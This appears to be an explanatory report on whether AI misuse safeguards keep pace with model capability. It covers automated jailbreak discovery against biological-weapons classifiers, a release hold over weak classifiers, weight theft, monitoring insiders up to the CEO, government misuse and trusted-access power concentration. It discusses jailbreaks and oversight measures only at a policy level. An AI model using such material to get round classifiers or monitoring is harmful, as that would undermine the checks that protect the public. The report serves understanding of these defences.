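Stronger models make each successful act of misuse more dangerous. If the damage per success doubles with each generation of models, safeguards have to halve the share of attempts that succeed each time just to keep expected harm from rising.

| How much each generation of safeguards cuts successful attempts (invented figures) | Expected harm after five generations, if damage per success doubles each time |
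|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 times as high |
| 50% | Unchanged |
| 60% | One third as high |

A small difference between how fast safeguards improve and how fast models' capabilities improve decides whether the harm from misuse grows or shrinks. Nobody has measured both rates in comparable units. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked how long its experts need to break safeguards and the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, but a task that takes twice as long does not necessarily do twice the damage.

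Safeguards can benefit from better AI too. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. It hoped this would eventually keep its defences ahead of even state-sponsored teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

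Less than two months later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was holding back new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. The two announcements may concern different classifiers, or better testing may have exposed weaknesses that people had missed. Either way, finding jailbreaks faster did not ensure that the company could fix its classifiers in time for the next models.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This should help safeguards catch up. If they do, the failure justified only a temporary hold. A lasting stop would require evidence that safeguards keep falling further behind no matter how much effort developers put into them, and the November 2026 hold is only one case of safeguards being late.

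### Stolen weights, insiders and governments

Some people, such as those who steal a model's weights, can misuse it without getting past its access controls. RAND, a research institute, grades security against such theft, and its Security Level 4 would protect weights from state-level attackers. Since February, Anthropic has recommended this level to the industry for its higher danger thresholds but has not promised to reach it alone. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists it as a recommendation.

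The security standard that Anthropic promises to meet does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. In 2025 the company explained that its biological threat model involved many people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. It thought the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. That is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights, as an intelligence service probably would, but not if the thief publishes them, because everyone would then have access to an unguarded model.

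Holding back a release does not prevent weight theft, because the weights already exist on the developer's servers. Weight theft is therefore the best misuse-related reason for a training delay like Anthropic's, as long as the developer uses the time to improve security.

Employees can also misuse a model without stealing anything, since internal tools often have fewer restrictions than the public product. For companies whose models can automate research, Anthropic recommends restricting and monitoring everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". At that level of capability, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour.

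Logs are a weaker check on a chief executive, who may be able to overrule the people reading them. Outside evaluators would be harder to overrule. Holding back a model's release doesn't solve this problem, because staff often keep using the model while the public waits. But a company can extend a hold to its own staff. Anthropic recently limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

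Misuse by governments is even harder to prevent with these measures. A government agency will pass identity checks, and the company may relax its filters for the agency's staff. Amodei fears that AI could help a government infer citizens' private thoughts from widely available data, or command armed drones that would carry out even unlawful orders. A developer can write limits into its contracts, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much pressure a company may face when it insists on them.

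Amodei's remedies for this are mostly laws. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, put those used elsewhere under the oversight of courts and legislatures, and stop agencies from buying bulk personal data that they could not otherwise collect. A training pause would delay officials' access to stronger tools but would not stop them from using current ones, which are already good enough to build a surveillance system covering millions of phones.

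### Whether trusted access concentrates power

Trusted access programmes reduce misuse by strangers, but they also give selected organisations abilities that others lack. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, it decided which companies could use it to look for flaws in the world's software. Such decisions matter more as models become more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

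He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to AI advice at least as good as the AI the government uses against them. This right's conflict with restricted models is small for now, because Fable's filters are meant to block dangerous biology and hacking, not legal advice. It would become serious if agencies received a much stronger model months before the public did.

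Withdrawing a model from all customers would avoid favouring some of them, but the developer would still have it. Under a partial hold, the government and large companies also keep access, which protects more people from attack but leaves everyone else more dependent on them. Developers could limit the imbalance by setting an end date for exclusive access and publishing the admission criteria. They could also admit small security teams and public-interest researchers, though this would create more accounts that someone could steal or misuse.
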